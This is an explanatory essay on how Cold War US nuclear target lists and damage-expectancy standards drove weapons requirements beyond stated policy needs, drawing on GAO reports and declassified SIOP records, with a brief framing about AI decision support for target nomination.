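# Growth of military target lists beyond strategic need, and what AI decision support would do to it

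## How does a target list become a demand for weapons?

A military target list records the places and things that a country's forces plan to strike in a war. Throughout the Cold War, American planning staffs compiled nuclear target lists and worked out how many weapons it would take to cover them. They passed the result to their superiors as a requirement, a formal statement of how many targets the forces must hit, or how many weapons they must hold, to carry out their orders. Several presidents and service chiefs thought these requirements were far larger than the national purpose called for, but the requirements kept growing. This history is newly relevant because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to find and rank targets, work that analysts used to do by hand.

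Until 1992, the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command (SAC) operated the country's long-range nuclear bombers and land-based intercontinental missiles. By the late 1950s the other services and the regional commanders also had nuclear weapons and, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records, were planning to hit many of the same places. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration created the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) at SAC headquarters, with SAC's commander as its director, to write a single target list and a single war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). The first version, SIOP-62, took effect on 1 April 1961. US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) replaced SAC in June 1992 and took over the planning.

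### From the president to the war plan

The fullest official description of how a target list became a demand for weapons is *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a short fact sheet from Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office). The fact sheet divides the process into four steps.

First, the president signs a broad directive, usually after a review by the National Security Council. President Reagan signed the one in force in 1991 a decade earlier, in 1981, and President Bush reaffirmed it in 1989. It called for a range of attack options, general targeting objectives, wide categories of target and a reserve force.

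Second, the Secretary of Defense issues the NUWEP, a policy document of fewer than twenty pages. It contains planning assumptions, types of target within each category, and constraints such as limits on unintended damage. It also includes reasons for its guidance, such as why planners should concentrate on certain industries. The National Security Archive (2020) cites the 1974 NUWEP as a case in which civilian officials used presidential guidance to make commanders develop options ranging from limited strikes to major ones.

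Third, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turns this into an annex of about 250 pages. The annex specifies how many attack options the planners must prepare, what each should accomplish, and how much damage each kind of target must sustain. Officials call everything passed down through these three steps "guidance."

Fourth, the JSTPS writes the SIOP itself. That took about eighteen months, and a new plan came into force every October.

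The guidance gets longer at each stage, from a few general principles to a thick annex to a plan that matches individual weapons to individual points on the ground, and each time somebody has to decide what the shorter text above it meant. Pentagon civilians knew this, and before changing the NUWEP they asked the JSTPS how it would interpret the new wording and how that would affect the plan. They also checked the finished SIOP against the guidance, though they relied on a summary briefing.

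This account calls for some caution because the auditors never saw the policy documents and relied largely on what officials told them. Two decades later, GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (2012) reports that the process had stayed "virtually unchanged", with STRATCOM now writing the plan. The Pentagon again withheld the guidance and gave briefings on it instead.

### From the inventory to the aimpoint

In the fourth step, planners began with the Defense Intelligence Agency's inventory of potential targets. The JSTPS then selected the target base, which was all the installations in the inventory that it judged to fit the guidance. These fell into four categories: nuclear forces (including missile silos and bomber bases), leadership (including command posts), other military forces (including barracks, supply depots and tank yards), and war-supporting industry (from ammunition factories to steel and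 electric power). A term like "supply depot" leaves much room for interpretation. The JSTPS decided which installations to target, although a constraint in the guidance could spare an important one.

The staff next set the aimpoints, the exact spots at which to aim weapons, which nuclear planners call desired ground zeros. According to GAO, the staff used a computer model to place each one where the weapon of lowest yield could do the required damage. One aimpoint can cover several neighboring installations, so there are fewer aimpoints than installations. There are usually more warheads than aimpoints because some warheads will fail to arrive. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen 2001), a study of declassified SAC and STRATCOM documents, gives SAC's 1991 rule of thumb of 20 warheads for every 8 aimpoints. At that rate, the 6,000 warheads allowed by the START I arms treaty would serve 2,400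 aimpoints, covering between 2,500 and 3,500 installations.

The number of weapons needed for a target depends on the damage criterion, which sets how much destruction an attack must cause and with what probability. The 1960 guidance is available only with deletions, but the National Security Archive infers that it called for a 90 percent probability of severe damage to nuclear forces and, in cities, a 90 percent probability of destroying half the industrial floor space.

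Damage expectancy is the planners' estimate of how well they will do against that standard. It combines the chance that a weapon survives, works and gets through to its target with the chance that its explosion then causes the required damage. A damage expectancy of 60 percent means that each target has a 60 percent chance of suffering the specified damage. Targets that don't suffer it may come close or escape damage altogether. If the damage expectancy from one weapon is too low, planners can assign several to the same aimpoint, or back up a missile with a bomber. GAO observed that the people making these estimates "tend to be conservative", because they want to be sure of meeting the objective.

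Computers had a limited role in this work. Walker's *Strategic Target Planning* (1983), which draws on his own service with the JSTPS, describes an analyst who used the computer mainly to manage information and matched each weapon to a target himself. AI decision support software does more than manage information. It uses machine learning, which finds patterns in data instead of following only rules that a programmer wrote, to find, rank or recommend targets or plans for a person to approve. That approval separates it from a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own. According to the Department of Defense's 2020 handbook chapter *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, military commands "nominate, vet, and select" targets. Nominating a target means proposing to add a person, place or object to a strike list. Vetting means that people check that the target is what the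 proposer believes it to be and that they may lawfully strike it. AI decision support can produce many nominations, but people still have to vet them.

### From the plan back to the weapons

The SIOP was what planners call a capabilities plan, meaning it assigned whatever weapons existed. Such a plan need not create demand for new weapons, and GAO said the targeting process existed mainly to make the best use of the current arsenal. A separate process set requirements for five to ten years or more ahead, based on threats, technology and budgets. GAO called the relationship between the two processes "indirect" but described two ways the plan affected requirements.

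SAC's force planning was one way a target list became a demand for weapons. To work out what forces it would need in the future, SAC started from the current SIOP target base, added the threats it anticipated, and removed those it expected to fade. It could then compare its forces with the resulting target base and aimpoints to identify what they would lack. A loose reading of the guidance in one year's plan could therefore become the starting point for the next decade's forces, unless somebody questioned it.

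The other route was through damage expectancy. No attack option had to reach a fixed score, but if scores fell to a level that planners and policymakers judged unacceptable, GAO thought that force requirements would "quite likely" go up. Scores could fall even if nothing changed in the Soviet Union. American estimates of how much blast certain Soviet targets could withstand had changed several times, and only one of those changes followed from Soviet work to strengthen the targets. The others came from new weapons-effects tests, computer modeling or further intelligence. Raising the estimate for a target lowered its damage expectancy, which could lead the military to judge that it needed better weapons or more of them.

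Walker noted that when planners could not achieve the desired damage with any existing weapon, the country could either develop a new one or modify the damage criterion. Only developing a new weapon creates a requirement, so the demand for weapons depends heavily on who chooses.

In December 1960, Admiral Arleigh Burke, then head of the navy, gave his senior officers his view of the first SIOP in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*. He thought the target list was "probably bigger than necessary" and expected its size to determine future force levels "to a large extent". Burke had fought against giving SAC control of the planning, but his reasoning does not depend on that rivalry.

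In *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, the president's science adviser reported that much of the supposedly objective calculation rested on human judgment. This hardly mattered when the whole alert force was available, because it had enough weapons to wreck everything on the list even if they were assigned inefficiently. But planners would later have to plan for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack. If they assigned those weapons inefficiently, the calculated damage would be too low, and they would have "evidence" that the country needed more forces when it actually needed a better method.

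Before the JSTPS existed, a single document could be both a target list and a weapons request. Strategic Air Command's *Atomic Weapons Requirements Study for 1959* (1956) set out a target system and its justification, along with damage criteria, reserves and the selection of weapons. The National Security Archive (2015) counted the installations listed for each city, but censors had removed the number of weapons assigned to them.

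GAO's 2012 review found that the relationship was still indirect. It also reported that by then STRATCOM had formal channels for recommending the size and composition of the stockpile, and had been a key participant in the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, where the Pentagon set its requirements. "Indirect" fairly describes the procedure, since no formula turned targets into a budget request. The term is less helpful for judging STRATCOM's influence, because the command wrote the plan and also advised on how many weapons it needed.

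### What requirement inflation means

Requirement inflation is the growth of a stated requirement beyond what the political objective calls for, when the planning process itself produces the growth. The term doesn't imply bad faith, since a staff can inflate a requirement while obeying every instruction it receives. Kistiakowsky found that the planners were following their directives and using intelligence effectively, but he still wanted both the directives and the procedures reviewed. The definition is hard to apply because presidents seldom state their objectives precisely enough for anyone to derive a number from them. It is therefore important to rule out three other things that can look like requirement inflation.

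A target list may grow because the enemy has built more forces. If the aim is to destroy missile silos and the Soviet Union builds more of them, the number of weapons needed rises without anyone inflating it. The Naval History and Heritage Command attributes the energy of the American nuclear program to concern over Soviet warheads, bombers and missiles, and any account of the lists must include that concern.

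A deliberate safety margin is much easier to find and remove than caution that many analysts add separately, each to a different estimate. Since 1994 the United States has kept a "hedge" of warheads off its missiles and bombers, as insurance against technical failures or worsening conditions abroad. The hedge may be too big, and Kristensen points out that it also allowed Russia to keep thousands of extra warheads. But the government adopted it for a stated reason, and a later government can reverse the decision.

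Requirement inflation, which concerns what planners say they need, is different from overkill, which concerns an arsenal's total destructive power. Even a small arsenal can have an inflated requirement. Overkill was the subject of a dispute in the 1960s, when Seymour Melman, a professor at Columbia University, publicized a statistic for how many times over American forces could destroy Soviet cities. A critic in Air & Space Forces Magazine replied in 1964 that the figure assumed nearly all the weapons would arrive. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of the force, only 30 percent of the remainder worked, and defenses shot down 70 percent of those, about one percent would get through.

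The first of three signs of target list inflation is a list that grows while the objective stays the same. Walker cites a 1979 report that the American target list had been growing by about 10 percent a year, a rate that doubles a list in a little over seven years. He attributes the long-run growth to refinements in targeting doctrine, real growth in the Soviet Union and better American intelligence. Only part of that growth could count as inflation. Better intelligence is hard to classify because finding an installation that was always there adds a target without adding a threat, yet the installation may matter a great deal.

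A second sign is that the list follows the supply of weapons. SIOP-62 used all the forces committed to it, and Burke doubted that the job required them all. In a January 1961 review quoted by the National Security Archive, General George Decker, the army's chief of staff, complained that the plan reflected the capability "of the forces made available". He wanted more precise objectives, which he believed could achieve more for the same effort or less. But Burke acknowledged that the JSTPS's ground rules required it to plan with the committed forces, so using every weapon is weak evidence by itself. The evidence is stronger when targets multiply along with the arsenal and the longer list is then used to argue for more weapons.

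The third sign, and probably the most telling, is a list that shrinks when people outside the planning staff examine it, although the objective has not changed. Kristensen reports that several years of Pentagon review cut the targets in the SIOP from some 16,000 in the mid-1980s to about 7,000 in 1991, while Reagan's 1981 directive remained in force. But officials told GAO that the last stage of the review, which the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs began in November 1989, had significantly changed the guidance used to develop the SIOP and had taken account of events in Eastern Europe, where communist governments were falling. The cut of about 9,000 targets may therefore reflect both changes in the world and the removal of targets that nobody had previously questioned.

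## How far did US nuclear target lists outgrow the stated need?

Measuring requirement inflation takes records of how long the target lists were and what the government wanted them to achieve. Historians have recovered many of the target counts and most of the policy statements from declassified files.

The early figures below come mainly from the historian David Alan Rosenberg, whose account appears in the Naval Historical Center's *More Bang for the Buck* (1994). For later decades, *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (McKinzie, Cochran and colleagues, 2001) gives counts that rest partly on unnamed sources. It was written for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that wanted much smaller arsenals.

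Some of the figures count cities, while others count installations (such as a single airfield or factory), aimpoints, or weapons. SIOP-62, for example, had about three and a half installations and about three weapons for every aimpoint. Comparing the 70 cities of 1948 with the 3,729 installations of SIOP-62 would exaggerate the growth, because one large city can contain well over a hundred installations.

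| Year | Plan or count | Cities or installations | Aimpoints | Weapons | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | Air offensive plan | 70 cities | – | 133 | Rosenberg |
| 1955 | Potential airfield targets; US stockpile | about 960 airfields | – | 2,280 in stockpile | Rosenberg |
| 1956 | SAC study of needs for 1959 | over 1,100 airfields and over 1,200 cities | 3,400 | still secret | National Security Archive |
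| 1956–57 | Army view of total needs | – | – | 151,000 | Rosenberg |
| 1959 | US stockpile | – | – | 12,305 | Rosenberg |
| 1960 | SIOP-62 | 3,729 installations | 1,060 | 3,267 | Rosenberg |
| 1961 | US stockpile | – | – | over 23,000 | Rosenberg |
| 1985 | Target base | about 16,000 installations | – | – | McKinzie and colleagues |
| End of Cold War | Target base | 12,500 installations | – | – | McKinzie and colleagues |
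| 2001 | Target base | about 2,500 installations | – | – | McKinzie and colleagues |

### From 70 cities to 16,000 installations

The 1948 plan was for a thirty-day air offensive that planners expected to kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. That spring the United States had few atomic bombs and only 35 bombers able to carry them, so planners chose the cities where each bomb would do the most damage to industry.

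The Joint Chiefs of Staff then added new kinds of target. In 1949, after the United States had committed itself to defending Western Europe, they approved attacks on refineries, power plants and other sites whose loss would slow a Soviet invasion. In August 1950 they gave top priority to destroying the Soviet Union's ability to deliver atomic bombs. The danger was real, since the Soviet Union now had the bomb, but the new priority also gave planners a reason to keep adding airfields. Rosenberg links this priority to the 960 airfields of 1955 and to much higher estimates of the weapons required.

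Early in 1956 the Joint Chiefs told the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the other commands to work out how many atomic weapons they would need in 1959. The government has declassified only SAC's study. Its weapon numbers are censored, but it still breaks down the 3,400 aimpoints. SAC called 2,345 of them "actual". The other 1,055, or 31 percent, rested on "projected intelligence". Some were sites that analysts expected to appear, and others were existing sites that nobody had yet located precisely. SAC described the weapons for these aimpoints as a reserve requirement, but said it kept no reserve "purely as such" and intended to assign the weapons to targets later.

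Some allowance of this kind was reasonable in a plan that looked three years ahead, because the Soviet Union was going to build more bases. Even so, almost a third of the aimpoints behind the request were places that planners could not yet locate. SAC also acknowledged that it had assigned weapons to some low-priority targets only because other commands wanted it to. It also asked for a 60-megaton bomb, which it had not assigned to any target in the study.

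SAC defended its target list by pointing out that it was within the bounds of an intelligence estimate that projected 5,975 targets in 4,500 areas for 1959. SAC had therefore left out some of the projected targets, although it had also added radar and anti-aircraft missile sites that the estimate did not cover.

The study also contains a shorter list, for which SAC had to work within a fixed supply of nuclear material, equivalent to 69,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. SAC listed 1,209 aimpoints under that limit and 3,400 without it, or 2.8 times as many, for the same war in the same year. Censors have removed part of the description of the shorter list, so it is impossible to tell what SAC thought the smaller attack would fail to achieve. But the comparison is good evidence that the supply of weapons helped determine how many targets SAC said it needed to hit. The National Security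 Archive cautions that neither list was a war plan, and SAC expected to refine both.

The army, like SAC, had large requirements. In 1956 and 1957, its leaders were considering a total of 151,000 nuclear weapons: 104,000 for the battlefield, 25,000 for air defense and 20,000 to support allies. (The parts add up to 149,000.) The 151,000 total was about twelve times the American stockpile of 1959. Army leaders said a typical field army would use 423 weapons in one day of intense combat, not counting anti-aircraft missiles. At that rate, the battlefield weapons would have supplied ten armies for a little over three weeks. The army was also criticizing SAC at the time for asking for too much, which suggests that a service could see inflation in a rival's requirement more easily than in its own.

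SIOP-62, which the JSTPS finished in December 1960, is the first plan for which all three counts are available. With at least fourteen hours' warning, the full US force would have sent 3,267 weapons, totaling more than 7,800 megatons, against 1,060 aimpoints. The planners classed 800 of these as military, but the attack would also have struck more than 150 urban areas. With only fifteen minutes' warning, the alert force would have sent 1,685 weapons against more than 650 aimpoints. Totals vary slightly between sources. One National Security Archive collection gives 3,500 weapons and 1,050 aimpoints for the full force, and another gives 1,706 weapons and 725 targets for the alert force.

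The 1948 plan and SIOP-62 offer the best like-for-like comparison of weapon numbers, since both were plans for an all-out strategic attack. The number of weapons grew almost 25-fold in twelve years. Estimated deaths grew about a hundredfold, from 2.7 million to 285 million, partly because the later plan included China and used hydrogen bombs.

The stockpile grew quickly too, from 12,305 weapons in 1959 to more than 23,000 in 1961. But SIOP-62 would have used only about one in seven of the weapons in the 1961 stockpile, so its target list alone cannot explain the size of the arsenal. Planners also allocated weapons to other users, including NATO's supreme commanders, whose allocation grew from 80 weapons in 1952 to more than 3,500 in 1958.

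A count of weapons also doesn't show changes in their explosive power. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *1950s nuclear target list offers chilling insight* (2015), put the total yield of the American arsenal at about 20,000 megatons in 1959 and said it fell by half over the next year or two, after Eisenhower pushed for cuts. The number of weapons nearly doubled during that decline. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements would have doubled the stockpile again by the end of the decade, but it leveled off at about 32,500 weapons in the mid-1960s.

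SIOP-62 listed 3,729 installations, and by 1985 the target base had reached about 16,000. That would imply growth of about 6 percent a year for a quarter of a century, but the figures are not exactly comparable. The target base was the pool from which planners drew targets, while the SIOP-62 figure covers the target list for one plan. Soviet forces had also grown enormously in the meantime.

The numbers fell after 1985. McKinzie and colleagues give 12,500 installations for the end of the Cold War, while Kristensen gives about 7,000 targets in 1991. These figures are hard to reconcile unless they describe different dates or different lists, but both accounts start from about 16,000 and show a large drop. By 2001, after changes in the guidance and the collapse of the Soviet Union, the target base had fallen to about 2,500 installations, with some 2,000 in Russia, 300 to 400 in China and 100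 to 200 elsewhere.

By then, the length of the list depended much more on what planners chose to include than on what they could find. The American intelligence database held 150,000 to 160,000 military targets worldwide, and STRATCOM selected fewer than 2 percent of them. Using only unclassified material such as maps and commercial satellite images, McKinzie and colleagues compiled almost 7,000 possible targets in Russia alone, more than three times as many as STRATCOM had there.

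### What national policy called for

From 1945 until 1974, the people who wrote the target lists had little guidance because the United States had no detailed national policy on how to use nuclear weapons. It had only a series of short statements by the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on defense and foreign policy.

The council adopted the first, NSC 30, in September 1948, during the Berlin crisis. Truman had rejected the Joint Chiefs' first atomic war plan that spring and ordered a conventional one instead, until his Secretary of Defense reversed the order. This left the armed forces unsure whether they could plan for atomic war. The council originally meant to settle when and how the country might use the bomb, but it ended up endorsing an air force paper that argued against limiting the military's options. NSC 30 required the armed forces to be ready to use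 "all appropriate means available, including atomic weapons", and to plan accordingly, but only the president could decide to use atomic weapons. It named no targets and set no level of damage, so Rosenberg concludes that it left the military free to plan for nuclear war by its own judgment.

In 1956, NSC 5602/1 replaced the earlier policy. It called for the United States to "integrate nuclear weapons with other weapons in the arsenal" and to use them in general war and smaller conflicts when the president authorized it. The policy could have supported a range of plans, including limited ones, but Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson narrowed it toward the largest kind. He ruled that planners should assume the United States would use atomic weapons from the start of any general war.

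The third statement, NSC 5904/1 of March 1959, set out the war aims: the United States was to prevail and survive, and to fight until the Soviet Union and China had "lost their will or ability to wage war". The only restraint on the nuclear offensive was to avoid unnecessary destruction in uninvolved countries, and only where this was feasible and did not endanger the other aims. The text was still secret when Rosenberg wrote, so he relied on a draft and on records of the council's discussions. If his reading is right, the statement was looser than its 1954 predecessor, which had included the aim of winning the Soviet population over to the American side, something that would have been hard to reconcile with destroying their cities.

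The armed forces sometimes wanted clearer guidance than presidents gave them. In October 1953 Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed a graduated policy in which the first nuclear strikes would fall on the military forces attacking the United States or its allies. Eisenhower was content with the existing wording. Officials under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson drafted several statements of war aims and nuclear policy, and the Joint Chiefs made clear that they would value such guidance, but neither administration issued one.

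More specific instructions existed at lower levels. The Joint Chiefs approved a nuclear annex to their annual war plan, and in 1960 they set the damage criteria for SIOP-62. But these instructions were largely the military's own interpretation of what presidents had not specified.

### Smaller yardsticks

Several groups inside the government tried to work out how much would be enough. In August 1956, two months after SAC completed its study, the navy began looking for a "minimal target system", the smallest set of targets the United States could threaten and still deter the Soviet Union. By the following summer, army and navy planners had jointly criticized SAC's requirements and shown, according to Rosenberg, that SAC was assigning more weapons to installations than necessary.

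In late 1957 this work led to a proposal for a second target list, known as the "alternative undertaking". It was meant for a case in which a Soviet surprise attack left the United States with only a quarter of its nuclear strike force. The proposed targets were mainly centers of government and population. Planners would include the remaining Soviet nuclear forces only "to the extent profitable", since many of the missiles and bombers would already have left their bases. If a quarter of the force could do enough damage to deter an attack, the other three quarters might not be needed. The list was officially a supplement to the existing, longer ones, but it could have replaced them if the government had chosen to move money from nuclear forces to conventional ones. Work on it continued into 1960.

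The navy's broader proposal was finite deterrence, the idea that a limited force able to survive any attack and destroy a limited set of targets would be enough to deter the Soviet Union. A navy report of December 1957, collected in *How Much is Enough?* (Burr, 2009), held that deterrence depended on the "assured delivery of rather few weapons". It estimated that ten weapons reaching their targets would cause a quarter as many casualties as the first hundred. Returns diminish this quickly because the largest cities are targeted first. Beyond a certain point, therefore, more weapons add little to a force designed to punish an attacker.

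The navy planned to base this force on its new Polaris submarines, which carried sixteen missiles each and were very hard to find. In early 1960 officials told Maurice Stans, Eisenhower's budget director, that Polaris could destroy 232 targets, which was enough "to destroy all of Russia". When Stans asked why the country then also needed land-based missiles, SAC's aircraft and overseas bases, they replied that this was "someone else's problem".

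The navy estimated that it would need about 45 submarines, since some would always be in port or in transit. They would have carried 720 missiles. SIOP-62, finished later the same year, had more than four times as many aimpoints as the navy had targets, and used more than four times as many weapons as the fleet would have carried. These ratios are rough because it is unclear whether the navy's 232 "targets" were cities, installations or aimpoints.

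There are good reasons not to treat the navy's figure as the true requirement. The navy stood to gain from a strategy built around its own submarines, and in 1961 senior officers on Burke's staff worried that one proposal for an all-navy force would look "parochial". Burke himself wanted to keep some bombers and land-based missiles. The strategy also depended on threatening to kill huge numbers of civilians, because its targets were largely cities. Its supporters replied that SAC's plan would kill more, because it used high-yield weapons that exploded at ground level and spread fallout.

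In January 1961 General David Burchinal, a senior air force planner, made the service's main objection: a force useful only for retaliation would not stop the Soviet Union from attacking American allies. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, rejected finite deterrence that September on similar grounds. He also wanted to be able to strike Soviet military targets after an attack, to limit the damage that the remaining Soviet forces could do. He nevertheless supported 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly the number Burke had wanted, and later added 1,000 Minuteman land-based missiles, making the navy's deterrent one part of a much larger force.

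Three years later McNamara made a similar estimate. In a December 1964 memorandum to Johnson, he calculated that 400 weapons could kill nearly 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy almost three quarters of Soviet industry, and that doubling to 800 would add little. He drew no conclusion about the size of the force, and elsewhere in the memorandum he supported a larger one that could also limit damage to the United States. By 1986, long out of office, he was writing that 500 warheads or fewer would be enough. According to the National Security Archive, the levels in the 2010 New START treaty were very close to those Burke had contemplated half a century earlier.

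### How much of the growth was excess?

By the navy's reckoning, SIOP-62 was several times larger than it needed to be to deter a Soviet attack on the United States. But the official aim in 1960 was to prevail in a war and destroy the enemy's will or ability to fight. Almost any airfield, depot or steel mill contributes something to a country's ability to fight, so it is hard to prove that a list drawn up for this aim is too long. McNamara ran into the same difficulty. After he announced in 1962 that American strategy would focus on military targets, SAC's leaders asked for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD*. His adviser William Kaufmann recalled that McNamara kept asking him what the ceiling was.

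The stated need was never precise enough for anyone to say by what percentage the target lists exceeded it. Historians who call the lists excessive are usually comparing them with a different objective, such as deterrence, or with their own judgment of what a sane government could want.

The best evidence of inflation comes from cases where someone arrived at a smaller number for the same objective. The joint army and navy critique of 1957 is one such case, because it concerned how many weapons SAC needed for the installations it had already chosen. But both services were competing with SAC for money, which weakens the critique as evidence.

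A study by a committee of the NSC staff provides better evidence. Eisenhower ordered the study in 1958 to determine the minimum force adequate for deterrence and retaliation. The committee, which reported in February 1960, instead took up the more demanding question of what would allow the United States to prevail, in keeping with NSC 5904/1. It recommended a mix of military and urban-industrial targets much like SAC's, but Rosenberg notes that the set was smaller than the one SAC was already targeting. At least part of SAC's list therefore exceeded what even a war-winning strategy required.

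The growth between 1948 and 1960 is harder to separate into needed and excess targets. The Soviet Union acquired nuclear weapons and the bombers to deliver them, and any American government would have added targets in response. Better intelligence also revealed sites that planners hadn't known about. Neither change explains why SAC's list for 1959 was nearly three times as long when the supply of nuclear material was unrestricted, or why the army thought it might need 151,000 weapons. National policy did not require either number, but nothing in it ruled them out.

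## How did the planning arithmetic multiply the number of weapons?

SIOP-62 had about three weapons for each aimpoint. Planners got the number of aimpoints from the target list, then set the number of weapons for each by calculating how likely an attack was to succeed and applying the standard of success they had to meet. Two staffs with identical target lists could therefore ask for very different numbers of weapons.

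### The two formulas

GAO gives the formula for damage expectancy:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

The probability of arrival is the chance that a weapon survives until launch, works properly and gets through the enemy's defenses. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, the target's size and hardness (how much blast it can withstand), and the distance between the target and the aimpoint.

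Planners calculated some of these estimates by multiplying several others. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), an internal account of how the staff prepared SIOP-63, defines a missile's reliability as the chance that it responds to the order, times the chance that it launches, times the chance that it reaches the target area, times the chance that its warhead explodes.

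Suppose that a missile has an 80 percent chance of arriving and, if it arrives, an 87.5 percent chance of doing the required damage. Its overall chance of success is 0.8 × 0.875, or 70 percent. Planners who want more certainty than that have to send more weapons. If one weapon succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n weapons all fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. To reach a required probability of success D, planners need:

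n = ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p), rounded up

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If p is 70 percent, each aimpoint needs one weapon to meet a requirement of 70 percent, two to meet 90 percent (together they give 91 percent), and four to meet 99 percent. A list of 1,000 aimpoints therefore needs 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 weapons, depending only on the requirement.

McNamara heard about this effect when he visited the JSTPS on 4 February 1961, soon after taking office. According to the National Security Archive, Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told him that lowering the required probability of severe damage from 90 to 70 percent would halve the force, while raising it to 99 percent would double the force. The worked example gives the same result, which doesn't depend on setting p at 70 percent because p cancels out when two requirements are compared. Before rounding,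 a 99 percent requirement takes exactly twice as many weapons as a 90 percent one, and a 70 percent requirement takes 52 percent as many.

The last few percentage points of certainty require many more weapons. In the example, 2,000 weapons would do the required damage to 910 of the 1,000 targets on average, and 4,000 would do it to 992. The additional 2,000 weapons would damage 82 more targets as required, which is about 24 weapons for each one.

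### A rising standard

For SIOP-62, the Joint Chiefs set standards for both damage and delivery. Besides the 90 percent standards for nuclear forces and industrial floor space, the censored guidance probably required a 90 percent chance of moderate damage to government and military control centers. For delivery, the Joint Chiefs required at least a 75 percent chance that the necessary weapons would reach the bomb release line, where an aircraft drops its bomb.

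*The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), a Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing for President Kennedy, explains that planners scheduled weapons against each aimpoint until they reached the assurance they wanted, which was often above the minimum. The average was 85 percent, which *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) links to higher weapons requirements. Admiral Burke complained that the figure was 97 percent for 202 of the aimpoints. By the formula, before rounding, 85 percent assurance takes 37 percent more weapons than 75 percent assurance does, and 97 percent takes two and a half times as many as 75 percent.

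Eisenhower had approved the 75 percent minimum in February 1960, relying on the NSC committee's study of how to prevail in a war. The study had concluded that a force able to deliver its weapons with 75 to 90 percent assurance should deter a general war. An assurance of 97 percent was therefore above even that study's range for deterrence.

SIOP-63 set a stricter standard than SIOP-62 for nuclear targets such as bomber bases and missile sites. It called for a 90 percent expectancy of severe damage, and planners now included every operational factor, such as losses before launch, when they calculated that expectancy. But the number of weapons in the plan rose only slightly, from 3,267 to 3,419, because both were capabilities plans, which assigned the weapons already available. The stricter standard could only create a calculated shortfall, which a command could then present as a requirement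 for more weapons.

The Joint Chiefs treated the 90 percent as neither a maximum nor a minimum. According to Strategic Air Command, planners could accept less damage if they had too few forces and aim for more against certain targets if they had enough. The guidance for SIOP-64 raised the figure to 95 percent for the most important nuclear targets and kept 90 percent for the rest. A June 1964 Joint Staff review of that guidance, quoted in the National Security Archive's *US nuclear war plan option sought destruction China Soviet Union viable societies* (2018), described 90 percent as "highly desirable and probably attainable with the available forces".

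A standard that depends on the available forces cannot show whether those forces are too large. If the arsenal grows, planners can meet a higher standard and may then treat it as normal when they estimate future needs. The reasons for choosing 95 percent remain unclear. In the worked example, that standard requires three weapons per aimpoint instead of two. The Joint Staff conceded that such high figures "may not be consistent with economical weight of effort" and recommended more specific instructions. Half a century later, the Obama administration weighed a similar trade-off in its review, between 90 and 75 percent.

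In the same 1964 review, the Joint Staff proposed lowering the damage requirements for an attack option meant to destroy China as a "viable" society. The existing guidance called for destroying 50 cities and 70 percent of industrial floor space. Killing 30 percent of the population, or 212 million people by the Joint Staff's estimate, would have required an "exorbitant" effort because most Chinese lived in the countryside. The Joint Staff therefore proposed destroying 30 cities and 50 percent of floor space and killing 30 percent of the urban population, and judged that China would still no longer be a viable nation. If that judgment was right, the original requirements called for more destruction than was necessary to meet the objective.

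In *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Oelrich (2001) concludes that the number of weapons the United States deployed in the Cold War did not result from careful quantitative analysis. Planners did a great deal of calculation, but the formula can only convert a standard into a number of weapons, and someone has to choose that standard.

### Damage that did not count

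During his visit McNamara asked how many weapons the JSTPS would assign to a city like Hiroshima or Nagasaki. The answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each, though York suggested the weapons might total a megaton. The bomb that destroyed much of Nagasaki in 1945 had a yield of about 22 kilotons. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so one 80-kiloton weapon would have damaged more than twice the area that the 1945 bomb did.

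The number of weapons grew partly because the damage criteria were so severe. Burke pointed out that the bombing of Hiroshima had permanently shut some facilities, yet the damage to them would not have met the SIOP-62 standard. The planners also counted only blast damage, leaving out fire and radiation, so they underestimated each weapon's effectiveness.

Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, summarizes the Stanford historian Lynn Eden's research on this omission. By the early 1950s, air force analysts had a numerical system that predicted blast damage quite accurately. They knew that nuclear explosions start fires, but thought that the spread of fire depended on too many unknowns to predict. Test staff made a house in Nevada highly fire-resistant before exposing it to a nuclear explosion, so that they could measure the effects of blast. Eden argues that this focus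 reinforced itself, because the planners' experience and methods concerned blast, so their tests taught them more about blast and little about fire. Her "very conservative estimate" is that mass fires would double the damage from modern nuclear weapons.

Senior officials raised the problem while the staff was preparing SIOP-62. In November 1960 Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates had an aide warn General Thomas Power, who commanded SAC and directed the JSTPS, that considering only blast might be increasing weapons requirements "unrealistically". Burke and Kistiakowsky made the same criticism. The JSTPS replied in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and cited Nagasaki as a city that had not had one. Eden disputes the example, arguing from the work of MIT scientist Theodore Postol that Nagasaki's valley acted like a fireplace and carried a mass fire uphill.

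In 1983 the physicists Harold Brode and Richard Small reported that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage. The Defense Nuclear Agency funded Brode's group to develop a method for including fire in the war plan. In the early 1990s Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the JSTPS, canceled the work. He considered fire unpredictable and told Eden that it was "gravy", since it only added to the destruction.

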